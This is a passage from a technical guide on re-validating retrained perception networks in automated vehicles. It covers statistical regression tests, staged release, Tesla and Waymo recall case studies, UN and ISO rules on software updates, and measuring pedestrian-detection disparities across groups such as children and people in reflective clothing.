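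The set includes 500 foggy frames, on which the number of correct answers falls from 480 to 440. The net loss is 40, but the test statistic is calculated from the separate numbers of gains and losses. The old version missed only 20 foggy frames, so the new one gained at most 20 and lost between 40 and 60. The statistic is therefore between 40² / 80 = 20 and 40² / 40 = 40. Even at the lower end, the evidence for a loss in fog is as strong as the evidence for the overall improvement. The negative flip rate in fog is between 8% and 12%.

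Both results assume that the frames are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. At 173 frames per approach, the 500 foggy frames would come from about three approaches, and the net loss of 40 could come from the network overlooking a single sign for 1.3 seconds. If frames from the same approach tend to flip together, the effective sample size shrinks, and the team has to divide the statistic by the same factor. With 173 frames per approach, a correlation of only 0.025 gives a factor of 5.3, which is enough to lower the statistic from 20 to below the 3.84 threshold. Counting each approach as one case avoids the problem.

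A result below 3.84 does not show that an update is safe. Suppose the team runs the 600 foggy approaches from the risk entry, and the new version finds four signs that the old one missed but misses 11 that the old one found. The statistic is 49 / 15, or about 3.3, so the difference could be chance. But under the risk entry, the team should hold the release if the new version misses even one sign that the old one found.

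Testing many slices produces false alarms. A team that applies the test to 100 slices at the 5% level should expect about five even if nothing has changed. Requiring stronger evidence for each slice reduces false alarms, but the team will then overlook more real losses. A sensible compromise is to set fixed limits for the few slices where a miss could kill somebody, and to use the test to decide which of the others to investigate.

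### The release decision

The team should hold this candidate because it is right in only 88% of the foggy frames, and the requirement is 95%. If the frames come from only three approaches, the team needs more fog recordings, but it still has no evidence that the candidate meets the requirement.

If 2% of real approaches are foggy, the new version will be right about 1.3 percentage points more often than the old one, so releasing it would mean fewer missed signs overall. That is a reasonable argument for release, but the fog requirement exists because drivers on the crossing road also see less in fog and have less chance of avoiding a car that fails to stop. If the team believes that 88% is safe enough, it should justify a lower requirement in the safety case before the next test, because the requirement is worthless if the team can waive it after a test as a release date approaches.

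The old version stays in the cars for now. Its 480 correct frames meet the requirement, but not by a wide margin, since a network with a true rate of exactly 95% would do at least that well nearly one time in five. The team can retrain with a larger share of foggy images, or release the candidate with the automated mode switched off in fog. The second option is quicker, but it removes a function owners already have and works only if the car can recognise fog reliably.

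### Replay and trial running

Image tests cannot show what the car will do. The simplest form of replay feeds recorded sensor data into the complete driving software. This works until the new version drives differently from the car that made the recording. If it brakes earlier at a junction, for example, the recorded images no longer match its position. A closed-loop simulation solves this by calculating a new view after every action. This matters because, in ContinualDrive, several planners matched human paths better after an update but drove worse. However, simulated images may lack details that affect a network, and simulated road users react only in ways their programmers expected.

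A new version can be tested in real cars, where it processes live images while the old version stays in control. Engineers compare the two outputs. This test, often called shadow mode, exposes the new version to roads and weather missing from the recordings, and to the timing and temperature of the cars' hardware. The chip must have room for both networks.

Nobody labels these images in advance, so a disagreement does not show which version is right. In the example, the versions differed on 500 of 10,000 frames. At that rate, if one frame in 100 shows a stop sign, a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce 54 disagreements an hour, and 1,000 cars would produce 54,000. People can check only a sample, which should include every disagreement in a critical slice. Comparing the versions does not reveal signs that both miss. It also does not test how the new version handles the results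 of its own decisions, such as a following driver's reaction to unnecessary braking.

### Staged release and rollback

Next, the manufacturer installs the update in a small part of the fleet and waits. The number of cars and the length of the wait determine how rare a fault the manufacturer can detect. Suppose the update causes an average of one false emergency stop per 100,000 km. If 1,000 cars each drive 40 km a day, they need about eight days for a 95% chance of at least one such stop. After two days, the chance is only about 55%. The cars should also cover the whole operating domain.

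Rollback returns the cars to the old version. It works only if the old version is still compatible with everything else that has changed in the vehicle, and if someone has decided in advance which reports from post-release monitoring will trigger it. Two American recalls show how much this process can vary.

### Tesla's release 10.3

On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software to a group of early-access customers. Despite its name, the product was a driver assistance system. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking.

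Tesla described its response in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a form that manufacturers must file with NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator. Within hours, the company cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By that evening, its engineers could reliably reproduce the fault and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Claims Journal (2021) quotes NHTSA as confirming that Tesla uninstalled 10.3.

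In December, Tesla told NHTSA that the recall covered 11,728 vehicles and that it had received 39 related customer reports. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

The cause was a communication fault between two chips, not the learned component. The update had introduced the fault, which appeared when a car woke from a mode in which one of the chips was asleep. The neural networks on that chip then ran less consistently than they should have and sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle, which the car's software classified as an imminent collision. The correction repaired the communication between the chips. This was a software error of the kind ISO 26262 covers, although its effects reached the brakes through the networks.

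Running the networks on recorded images in a data centre would not have revealed the fault, because a data centre has no sleeping chip. A test on the car's own hardware could have revealed it if the test had started from every power mode. A smaller first stage of the release might also have helped. At the reported rate of about one per 300 cars (39 reports in total), a first group of 100 cars would have had only a 28% chance of producing at least one report over the same period, but a group of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance. These figures are rough, because some owners may have reported twice and others not at all.

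Tesla's quick reaction carried a risk, because cars without emergency braking cannot brake for a pedestrian their driver has overlooked. When planning for rollbacks, manufacturers should decide in advance whether false braking or no automatic braking is more dangerous.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses and then drove on while the arm was still extended.

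Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its system had long included features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a taxi waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the taxi to clear the way. According to Waymo, this behaviour did not occur before that release, so it was a regression, caused by the interaction between the new prediction method and the unchanged features for priority vehicles.

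Waymo does not disclose in the recall report whether a trained network makes these predictions or whether the August change involved retraining, so it is not known whether a learned component was the cause. Developers commonly use networks for this task, so one may well have been involved. The remedy addressed the decision that followed the prediction. The corrected software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, so a wrong prediction alone should not set the car moving.

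Waymo's correction took much longer than Tesla's. Waymo deployed the August release broadly in mid-September, and the first known event occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. All 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The chronology contains no mention of a return to the version from before August. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the behaviour and knew of no collisions.

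Trial driving would probably not have revealed the fault. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a trial of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8% chance of including such an event. The true rate was presumably higher, since not every event leads to a citation, but a trial during the school holidays would have had almost no chance of including one.

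Replay suits this failure much better, because the recorded images remain valid while the taxi waits where the recording car stood. They stop being valid only when the new version moves off, which is itself the failure. A team could run every recorded school-bus stop through each release and require the car to stay still until the arm folds back. A test of the prediction component alone might have missed the fault, because predictions that are more accurate on average can still be wrong beside a school bus.

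Waymo's average safety record did not prevent the recall either. In the statement announcing it, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's chief safety officer cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have.

The incidents continued after the correction. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions one in Austin on 1 December. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, is still examining another from 12 January 2026, described in its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The taxi stopped and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove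 past the extended stop arms. The car acted on a person's mistake, and the August fault does not explain this case. A regression test for school buses therefore needs to include the remote assistants and the information they receive.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator said most of the incidents it had identified took place after the correction. That could be true even if the correction sharply reduced the incident rate, because the faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between then and the query. Comparing incidents per school-bus encounter before and after the correction would be more informative. According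 to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

### UN Regulation No. 156

Both companies released their updates in the United States, where no authority approves software before release. In countries that use type approval, a manufacturer must first determine whether an update affects an existing approval. The main rules for this are in UN Regulation No. 156, which entered into force in January 2021. They require a certified software update management system, meaning the manufacturer's processes for planning, assessing, recording and delivering updates. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, names ISO 24089 as the closest standard.

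Paragraph 7.1.1.9, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, lists three matters that the manufacturer has to consider:

- whether entries in the information package, the file that describes the approved vehicle, need to change
- whether the test results no longer cover the vehicle after the modification
- whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects its type approval

The manufacturer must also document each update's purpose and the systems it could affect, so an assessor can ask for the impact analysis.

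The regulation links approved software to a car through a software identification number, or RXSWIN, which the manufacturer defines. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R152SWIN identifies the software relevant to emergency braking under Regulation No. 152. Abate's slides for the car industry, *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI*, show the usual sequence, in which the manufacturer raises the RXSWIN if a change is relevant to the approval and otherwise leaves it the same.

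An inspector can use the number to check that a car carries the approved software, but not to judge how well that software works. If the manufacturer decides that retraining the stop-sign network is not relevant to the approval, the old and new networks can have the same number. An assessor should therefore ask for the reasoning behind every update, whether or not it changed the number.

Regulation No. 156 also requires that a car can restore the previous version, or reach a safe state, if an update fails or stops halfway. This requirement is narrower than the rollback that Tesla carried out. It does not apply, for example, when a network installs correctly but then misses signs in fog.

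Approval and registration rules can also make it difficult to update cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained that a change relevant to the approval needs an extension or a new approval, and that national registration laws did not yet uniformly allow such changes after registration. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) summarises a plan to amend 13 regulations by adding rules on updates and identification numbers. A manufacturer could then obtain separate software approvals for registered and new cars, with as little duplicate testing as possible. The responsible UN working party discussed the plan in September 2026 and will return to it at its next session.

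### Changes to an approved automated driving system

Regulations under the 1958 agreement normally require a manufacturer to notify the approval authority of changes to an approved type. The authority then decides whether it can revise or extend the existing approval or has to grant a new one. Regulation No. 185 is also under this agreement, and manufacturers should check its text for the exact procedure.

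Regulation No. 185 differs in the evidence behind the decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the group that wrote the regulation told WP.29 that it relies more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. For an update, the authority therefore has few fixed tests to repeat and has to judge whether the safety case still holds. In the fog example, the 95% would come from the manufacturer's safety case, so a fall to 88% would invalidate a claim in it even if the regulation contains no figure for fog.

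This judgement may be difficult at first. In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers and authorities can now raise such cases at a UN workshop on implementing the regulation, which first met in October.

Clause 14.8.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers retraining, re-validation and re-approval. In ISO's contents list, it follows clauses on evaluating risks found in the field and on countermeasures against them. Retraining is therefore one possible response to such a risk; a narrower operating domain is another. In the stop-sign example, re-validation would include the regression, slice and replay tests. Re-approval has to be a separate decision, because the specification has no pass marks that would make a test result sufficient for release. For each version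 that went into cars, an assessor should look for a dated decision signed by somebody other than the head of training. An annex entry titled "Analysis for differences" concerns the vehicle's own hardware, where Tesla's fault appeared.

WP.29 recommends that AI updates shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification. Despite the word "shall", the text is not binding, and it does not define "significantly". The recommendation dates from a 2023 draft resolution, which the working party in charge renamed a guidance document in January 2024 to reflect its level of maturity, according to the session reports on the text. Canada and the European Commission thought the document needed no endorsement, while OICA wanted one. WP.29 adopted it in June 2024.

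### When is a retrained model a new type?

The strictest position is that every retraining requires new validation, which fits Ullrich and colleagues' view that retraining makes earlier validation obsolete. Regulation No. 156 seems to support this position, since one of its criteria is whether test results still cover the vehicle. If the results apply to only one set of weights, they no longer cover the vehicle after any retraining.

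Such a rule would be easy to enforce, since anyone can check whether two files are identical. But it would treat a tiny correction like a redesign. It would also delay urgent repairs and encourage manufacturers to combine many changes into one large update, which is harder to test and diagnose. If Waymo had needed a new approval for its correction, more taxis might have passed school buses while it waited.

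Industry representatives prefer to focus on the system's function. Abate argues that manufacturers test software before release whether or not machine learning produced it, and that updates follow the same management process. On this view, a sign detector that still detects signs is the same type, as long as it passes the required tests again. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) similarly writes that a change affects an existing approval only if it concerns characteristics relevant to that approval, although every change requires regression testing. This approach works well for ordinary software, but how well it works for a network depends on how detailed the required tests are. The candidate in the example would pass a test of average accuracy with a better result than its predecessor, and the authority would not be told about its regression in fog.

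The Dutch proposal for an AI management system would shift the focus from individual updates to the process behind them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would complement the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. But the Waymo case suggests that a company with a sound process can still release a bad version. Waymo had field monitoring, a safety committee and a validation step, yet the faulty release reached the whole fleet.

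The disagreement is largely about what "significantly" means, which the release tests offer a way to define. When a manufacturer applies for approval, it could agree with the authority on a list of slices, a minimum result for each and a limit on negative flips. For an update within these limits, the manufacturer would only need to notify the authority and include the results. An update outside them would reopen the approval. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts plans for future changes to AI in medical devices on a similar principle. The night update would fall outside the limits because of its result in fog, even if few weights had changed, but a network trained from scratch could stay within them.

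The weakness of such an agreement is that its list of slices may be incomplete. A list drawn up before August 2025 might well have left out waiting taxis that mistakenly try to make way for a school bus. The authority would need the right to add slices after every incident and to run tests on some of its own recordings that the manufacturer has never seen.

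## Finding and reducing systematic performance disparities

The release tests compare a new network with the old one. A pedestrian detector can pass all of them and still miss children four times as often as adults, if the old version did too. To find such a disparity, a team has to compare miss rates across groups of pedestrians.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Statisticians, lawyers and safety engineers use the word "bias" differently. In statistics, it means a systematic error in an estimate. For example, a team that measures a detector's miss rate only on sunny days will underestimate it, however many images it uses. In law, bias usually means unequal treatment because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability, and whether a difference is unlawful depends on the statute and the circumstances. In vehicle safety, the concern is unequal error rates that put some road users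 at more risk. This includes groups that the law doesn't protect, such as road workers, if a car's detection system misses people in reflective jackets more often.

ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report on bias in AI systems, defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. "Treatment" includes perception and prediction, so unequal miss rates count as bias. Harmless differences also count, such as a car leaving more room for children than for adults. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 refers readers to this report for further guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 takes its AI terms from ISO/IEC 22989, except where they conflict with safety terms. ISO/IEC 22989 is a general AI vocabulary with the same broad definition of bias.

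In practice, ISO/PAS 8800 addresses a narrower problem. According to Hawkins, it requires teams to look for dataset shortcomings that could violate a safety requirement. A shortage of children in the images therefore matters because the car might hit a child. The UN's draft catalogue uses the safety meaning of bias most directly, in its paragraph on systematic performance disparities.

### Choosing and labelling the groups

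The team should choose groups by considering who the car could hit and what might make them hard to detect. For a pedestrian detector, it could define groups by body height, posture, use of a wheelchair or walking frame, clothing and skin tone. The team then adds conditions such as darkness, rain and parked cars that hide people's legs, and selects combinations based on its causal model, such as children between parked cars at dusk.

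Most driving datasets label everyone only as a person, so comparing groups requires extra labels. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) asked crowd workers to sort people in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, into lighter and darker skin types. In a trial on small images, even the same annotator gave inconsistent answers on different occasions, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels.

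For *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), two people independently labeled age and sex, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Even with careful labelling, many people cannot be assigned to a group, and studies define the groups differently. In the pilot data of *InsightBoard* (2026), a tool that displays a network's results by group, 64% of skin-tone labels are "unknown". *InsightBoard* lists 3,051 "young" people in BDD100K and Li and colleagues counted 190 children there, although both list 6,293 adults. Results for "children" therefore can't be compared across studies without checking who each study counts as a child.

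A minimum size for people in the image can also distort the comparison. Li and colleagues excluded anyone less than 50 pixels tall. A 1.1 m child standing 26 m away appears as tall in the image as a 1.7 m adult standing 40 m away, so a pixel limit removes children at distances where adults stay in the test. The remaining children are closer to the camera on average, which probably makes the gap between children and adults look smaller than it is on the road.

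### Measuring the gap

Suppose a team tests its detector on 1,000 adults and 200 children.

| Group | People | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| Children | 200 | 40 | 20% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| Everyone | 1,200 | 90 | 7.5% | 6.0% to 9.0% |

The overall miss rate of 7.5% is a poor guide to how often the network misses children, and it depends on who is in the test. With only 20 children and the same miss rate for each group, it would fall to 5.3% without any improvement in the network.

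The intervals come from the formula *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the miss rate and *n* the number of people. The formula fails for small groups with few misses. If the network finds all 20 wheelchair users in a test, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though a true miss rate of up to about 14% is consistent with that result.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, Li and colleagues use the two-proportion z-test. It divides the difference between the rates by the spread that chance would produce if both groups had the same true rate:

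*z* = (0.20 − 0.05) / √(0.075 × 0.925 × (1/1,000 + 1/200)) = 7.4

Any value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one as large as 7.4 in fewer than one in a trillion tests. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 21. These figures assume independent samples. If each child appears in five similar frames, with a correlation of 0.5, the 200 images provide only as much information as about 67 independent ones, and the children's interval widens to between 10% and 30%.

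A significant gap is not always a large one. With 100,000 people in each group, the test would flag a difference between 5.0% and 5.3%. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, therefore also report Cohen's *h*, which measures the size of a difference regardless of the number of people:

*h* = 2 × (arcsin √*p*₁ − arcsin √*p*₂)

By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The gap between adults and children in the example gives 0.48, and the gap between 5.0% and 5.3% gives 0.01.

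The opposite mistake, concluding that a disparity has disappeared because it is no longer statistically significant, is more dangerous. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the revised version of Li and colleagues' study, reports that three of four specialised pedestrian detectors no longer showed a significant age disparity in rain, and suggests that rain may reduce bias. But across all eight detectors, the average gap was 21.3 percentage points in dry weather and 21.6 in rain. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rain data included only about 20 children. The disparity probably remained, but the sample was too small to establish it statistically.

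The confidence threshold also affects the miss rate. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, the overall miss rate of one detector, Cascade R-CNN, rose from 1.2% with no threshold to 10.8% at a threshold of 0.75.

### Finding the cause

Ullrich and colleagues note that researchers still don't know how biases in data specifically affect safety. A team therefore can't calculate a disparity from the make-up of its dataset and has to find the cause by experiment. A good first step is to group the results by a factor that might explain the disparity, which in the example could be how tall people appear in the image.

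| Height in the image | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tall | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Small | 30 of 200 (15%) | 36 of 150 (24%) |

The network misses figures more often when they are small in the image, and most of the children are. If it missed children at the adult rate in each row, it would miss about 24 of the 200, or 12%. Size therefore accounts for about 7 of the 15 points. The other 8 points must have another cause, perhaps too few children in the training data or postures that adults rarely adopt.

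Li and colleagues also suspect that size contributes to the disparity, because they found that both children and undetected pedestrians tend to have smaller bounding boxes. Engineers can use this explanation to look for a remedy, but the disparity still matters because a car needs the same distance to stop for a child as for an adult. Engineers should compare people of equal height in the image when they look for the cause, and people at equal distance from the car when they judge the danger.

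Researchers can change one factor at a time in a simulator. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes tests in Carla, an open-source driving simulator, in which a detection disparity between body sizes disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. The disparities for body size and gender also shrank as fog thickened, but this is not necessarily an improvement, since a gap also closes when the detector starts to miss everyone. Because the simulator offered few characters, the researchers had only one pedestrian type for each skin-tone category, and an effect of clothing could look like an effect of skin tone.

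### Evidence from pedestrian detectors

The evidence is strongest for age. Li and colleagues tested eight publicly available detectors on four sets of street images. In the revised results, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, but the gap remained when the researchers randomly removed up to 80% of the adults, so the imbalance in the test data does not explain it. The rates are weak evidence of how production cars perform, because those cars combine many frames and often several sensors.

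The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. Wilson and colleagues compared eight detectors on 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. When a detector's box had to overlap the human-drawn one by at least 0.5, the usual threshold, average precision was 92.0% for lighter skin and 91.4% for darker skin. At a threshold of 0.75, it was 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less exact boxes around people with darker skin. An inexact box can cause an error in the distance estimate, but this is less dangerous than failing to detect the person.

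Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small. They calculated that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin. They ruled out the explanation that people with darker skin were more often partly hidden, because the gap grew slightly when they removed everyone who was partly hidden. The gap reversed at night, but the night images included only 15 people with darker skin.

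The first version of Li and colleagues' study reported an average gap of 7.5 percentage points in miss rate, and its title referred to a greater risk for people with dark skin. Almost all of the gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Each missed 38.78% of the 789 people with darker skin, which is odd for two different networks. The average gap for the other six detectors was 0.2 points. In the revised version, whose title no longer mentions skin tone, the average gap for all eight is 0.44 points, and YOLOX misses fewer than 6% of either group at every level of contrast. The original gap probably came from an error in the data or the analysis.

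Skin tone may still matter in some conditions. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a study in which precision was 2.8% lower for people with darker skin in low light. Low light also seems to make detectors miss women more often than men. In the first version of Li and colleagues' study, the detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but missed 36.6% of men and 40.1% of women at night. The revised version also reports that detectors miss women more often at night.

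Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked at posture instead, using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The eight detectors they tested more often missed people seen from the side, with straight arms, or with their legs straight and close together. The side view matters most for safety because people crossing the road are usually side-on to an approaching car. Hidden legs, which are common behind parked cars, were a larger problem than a hidden face. For one detector, ALFNet, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about 30 percentage points and a hidden nose by about 4.

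Researchers are still building datasets that include wheelchair users. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier set of more than 17,000 images, limited to indoor settings such as hospitals. *PMMA* (2026) presents a set of over 28,000 images covering nine categories of pedestrian, including users of wheelchairs, walkers and canes. But these images come from three videos, each filmed from two viewpoints, and amount to about half an hour of footage at the maximum rate of 15 frames a second. This footage is useful for training, but a manufacturer could not use it to support a claim about wheelchair users in general.

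### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

Tests of complete cars show whether a disparity affects braking. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult mannequin moved across the road. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips at the joints, which help human drivers recognise a moving person.

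Over 167 trials, the Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of its runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the mannequin with reflective strips, even under street lighting, where both had braked for the mannequin in plain black clothes. The Honda did not respond to the reflective jacket either. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline.

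They tested each combination of clothing and light no more than three times per direction of crossing, and did no statistical tests. The strips were also on black fabric, while road workers usually wear them on fluorescent material. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA, the American motoring association, dressed its mannequin in the fluorescent and reflective outfit common among road workers and tested four cars, also at 40 km/h. The table shows how often each car avoided the mannequin at night.

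| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

On average, the outfit made almost no difference, but the Accord never detected the mannequin wearing it. Five runs are too few to prove that the clothing caused this. The CR-V failed similarly in the IIHS tests, which makes a fault in Honda's systems more plausible, though the two cars may not share software. Neither test can show whether the fault lies in a learned component, the camera or the braking logic.

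Night performance has improved greatly since AAA's 2019 tests, when earlier versions of the same four models hit the mannequin in all 16 night runs. But Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design for the mannequin, and both studies recommend testing with more kinds of clothing. Manufacturers can run such tests without waiting for a new rating scheme.

### Requirements for the data

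ISO/PAS 8800 requires a defined lifecycle for every dataset used in development. The clause numbers below come from ISO's contents list, and the examples show how a team could apply each step to children.

| Step | Clause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | 11.4.3 | The images contain few children, so the car might fail to brake for one |
| Requirements | 11.4.4 | State how many different children the dataset needs, at which distances and in what light |
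| Design | 11.4.5 | Decide where to film, what to label and how to separate training from test images |
| Implementation | 11.4.6 | Collect and label the images |
| Verification | 11.4.7 | Check the dataset against the requirements |
| Validation | 11.4.8 | Check that the children in it resemble those the car will meet |
| Maintenance | 11.4.9 | Add missed children from the field and correct wrong labels |

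The specification also requires a team to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. An assessor can then ask why the dataset needs, say, 3,000 children and not 300.

Hawkins sorts the data requirements for the road-sign detector into relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Relevance means the images resemble what the car's own camera will see. Accuracy concerns the labels, and one rule requires each box to enclose the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden. For people, Wilson and colleagues point out that some datasets include a suitcase or umbrella in the person's box and others do not. If the training boxes leave out wheelchairs and the test boxes include them, the network can detect every wheelchair user and still fail the test of how well its boxes overlap the labelled ones.

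In Hawkins's example, a balanced dataset has an equal number of samples for every road sign. A pedestrian detector's dataset could meet the same rule without including any children, because all pedestrians belong to one class. A complete dataset covers every workable combination of the listed conditions, such as fog with glare. Completeness protects only the groups and conditions on the list, so for pedestrians the list has to include features such as height and mobility aids.

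Two choices in the example show how a dataset can pass these checks and still hide a disparity. The developers had too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so they merged these signs into one class. Suppose the merged test set contains 460 deer signs, of which the network misses 14, and 40 wild horse signs, of which it misses 16. The miss rate is 6% for the merged class but 40% for horse signs. Merging is reasonable if the car responds to both signs the same way, but the developers should still keep the original labels so that testers can score each sign separately. The merged class also doesn't meet the balance requirement as written, which calls for equal numbers of each sign, not each class.

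The other choice was to use German images for a British car. The developers checked that the two cameras performed comparably and removed signs that do not exist in Britain, but the data still lacked the British signs that German roads do not have. Some signs also look alike but mean different things. For example, a "50" sign limits drivers to 50 km/h in Germany and to 50 mph (80 km/h) in Britain. British traffic drives on the left, so most signs appear on the other side of the image, and mirroring the German images would reverse the lettering. German data is still useful, especially for stop signs, which look much the same in both countries. An assessor should ask how many verification images came from British roads and request a separate score for those images.

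### Weighing the remedies

When a group is rare in the training set, the obvious remedy is more data, which works best if the new images show many different people in many places. More data helps less when a group is hard to detect for another reason. Distant children, for example, cover few pixels, so a higher-resolution camera may help more.

Reweighting the existing training data costs less than collecting more. Engineers multiply the training error for one group, so that mistakes on that group have more influence on what the network learns. BDD100K's training images contained about 3.5 times as many labelled people with lighter skin as with darker skin. When Wilson and colleagues gave the smaller group a weight of 3, average precision at the strict overlap threshold rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker skin and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter skin. The gap shrank only from 6.3 to 5.1 points,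 a change within the variation between training runs. With a weight of 10, the gap was 5.8 points. Reweighting is worth trying, but it can't replace missing variety, because the network still trains on the same few people.

Lowering the confidence threshold detects more people in every group but also causes more false braking. A car can't use a lower threshold only for children, because it has to detect a person before it can tell that they are a child. It could use a lower threshold near schools.

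Another sensor helps if it doesn't share the camera's weakness. Thermal cameras detect body heat and lidar measures distance with its own light, so neither depends on street lighting. Each sensor's performance still needs to be compared across groups, because a child is also a smaller target for lidar. More sensors do not guarantee a better result. Two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's tests had radar as well as cameras, but the Subaru, which detects pedestrians with only a pair of cameras, did best by far.

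The team can also restrict the operating domain. A car can avoid conditions such as darkness or fog, but a manufacturer cannot keep children off the road, so the team has to restrict the car's speed instead. Suppose the network reliably detects adults at 40 m but children only at 26 m. With the braking and reaction time assumed for the stop-sign car, the car can stop within 40 m from 50 km/h and within 26 m from 40 km/h. Driving 10 km/h slower wherever children are likely would therefore protect them while engineers improve the network.

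Whatever the remedy, the team has to retest every group on fresh images, not only the one it meant to help.

### Equal error rates or a minimum for every group

Teams also have to decide when a disparity is small enough. One view is that error rates should be equal across groups. This prevents a manufacturer from achieving a good average by neglecting a small group, and researchers commonly measure fairness as the difference between two groups' miss rates. The other view is that every group should get at least a set level of protection, regardless of how much other groups get.

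A detector can have a smaller gap between groups and still miss more people in each group. In Li and colleagues' revised results, a detector called CSP missed about 50% of children and 37% of adults, a gap of 13 points. Faster R-CNN missed 26% of children and 5% of adults, a gap of 21 points. CSP is fairer by this measure, yet it misses almost twice as many children. A manufacturer could even close the gap by making its detector worse for adults, which would make no one safer.

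A minimum standard avoids this, and it fits ISO/PAS 8800 because a team can write it as a safety requirement and test it. But if the minimum is lenient, a manufacturer can stop once every group passes, even if one group still bears most of the risk. Equal miss rates would not make the risk equal either, because children are more likely than adults to run into the road without looking. A detector may therefore need to be better at finding children than adults.

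The conflict is often milder in practice. Reweighting helped both groups in Wilson and colleagues' tests. Among the eight detectors Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied, the one with the lowest overall miss rate also had the smallest disparities. A sensible rule is to set a minimum performance level for every group based on the harm a failure could cause, report the remaining gaps, and require a reason for any large gap that the team could reduce without harming other groups.

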